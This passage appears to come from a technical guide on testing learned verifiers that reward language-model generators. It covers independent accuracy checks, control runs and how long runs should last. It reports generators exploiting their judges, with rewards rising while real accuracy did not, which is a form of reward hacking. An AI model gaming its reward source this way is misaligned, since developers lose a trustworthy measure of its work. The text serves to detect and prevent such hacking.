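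The accuracy figure has to come from a source that played no part in the reward. Neither the verifier's teacher nor another language model on its own counts as independent. For maths and code, known answers and hidden tests are enough, provided the tester also reads a sample of the answers to catch errors in the checker. For essays or advice, people should compare the answers with those of the original generator, without knowing which is which. An 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference requires about 780 votes, excluding ties.

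Accuracy on the training questions is also a poor substitute. In Wang's runs it often rose early, mostly because the generators' random samples became more like their most likely answers. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the 1.5B generator's accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 23 points with random sampling, but by only 3.5 points when it always chose the most likely next token. The smaller gain could be due to chance. A tester should report both figures, because a developer who already uses the most likely answer would see little of the 23-point gain.

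Two control runs help to interpret the result. One uses the true answers as the reward, where they exist, and shows how much the generator could have improved with the same recipe. The other uses the verifier's base model, without the verifier training, and shows whether that training produced a better source of rewards. Each run needs repeating with different random seeds. For Wang's 1.5B generator and 3B judge, the best single run gained 8.5 points at one checkpoint, while the average gain across all runs never exceeded 3 points.

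A short run can rule out a bad verifier, but it can't guarantee that a good one will stay reliable. Most of Wang's generators were exploiting their judges within 50 steps, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, the generators' ratings rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. This suggests that the generators found their most effective strategy only then. The tester should therefore keep taking the independent measurement during the full run, and stop when accuracy no longer follows the reward. Starting with a short run is still useful because it takes much less computing time. Liu and colleagues' longest runs took about 120 hours on 64 processors, half of which ran the judge, so 200 steps would take about 20 hours on the same equipment.

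If the verifier fails, the developer can train a new one that starts from the generator's own model line and uses similar prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend copying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe in this way instead of using the model itself. The wrong answers that the old verifier accepted during the failed run are also useful training data. The new verifier may have blind spots that the old one didn't, so it should go through both tests again, with the generator reset to its original weights.
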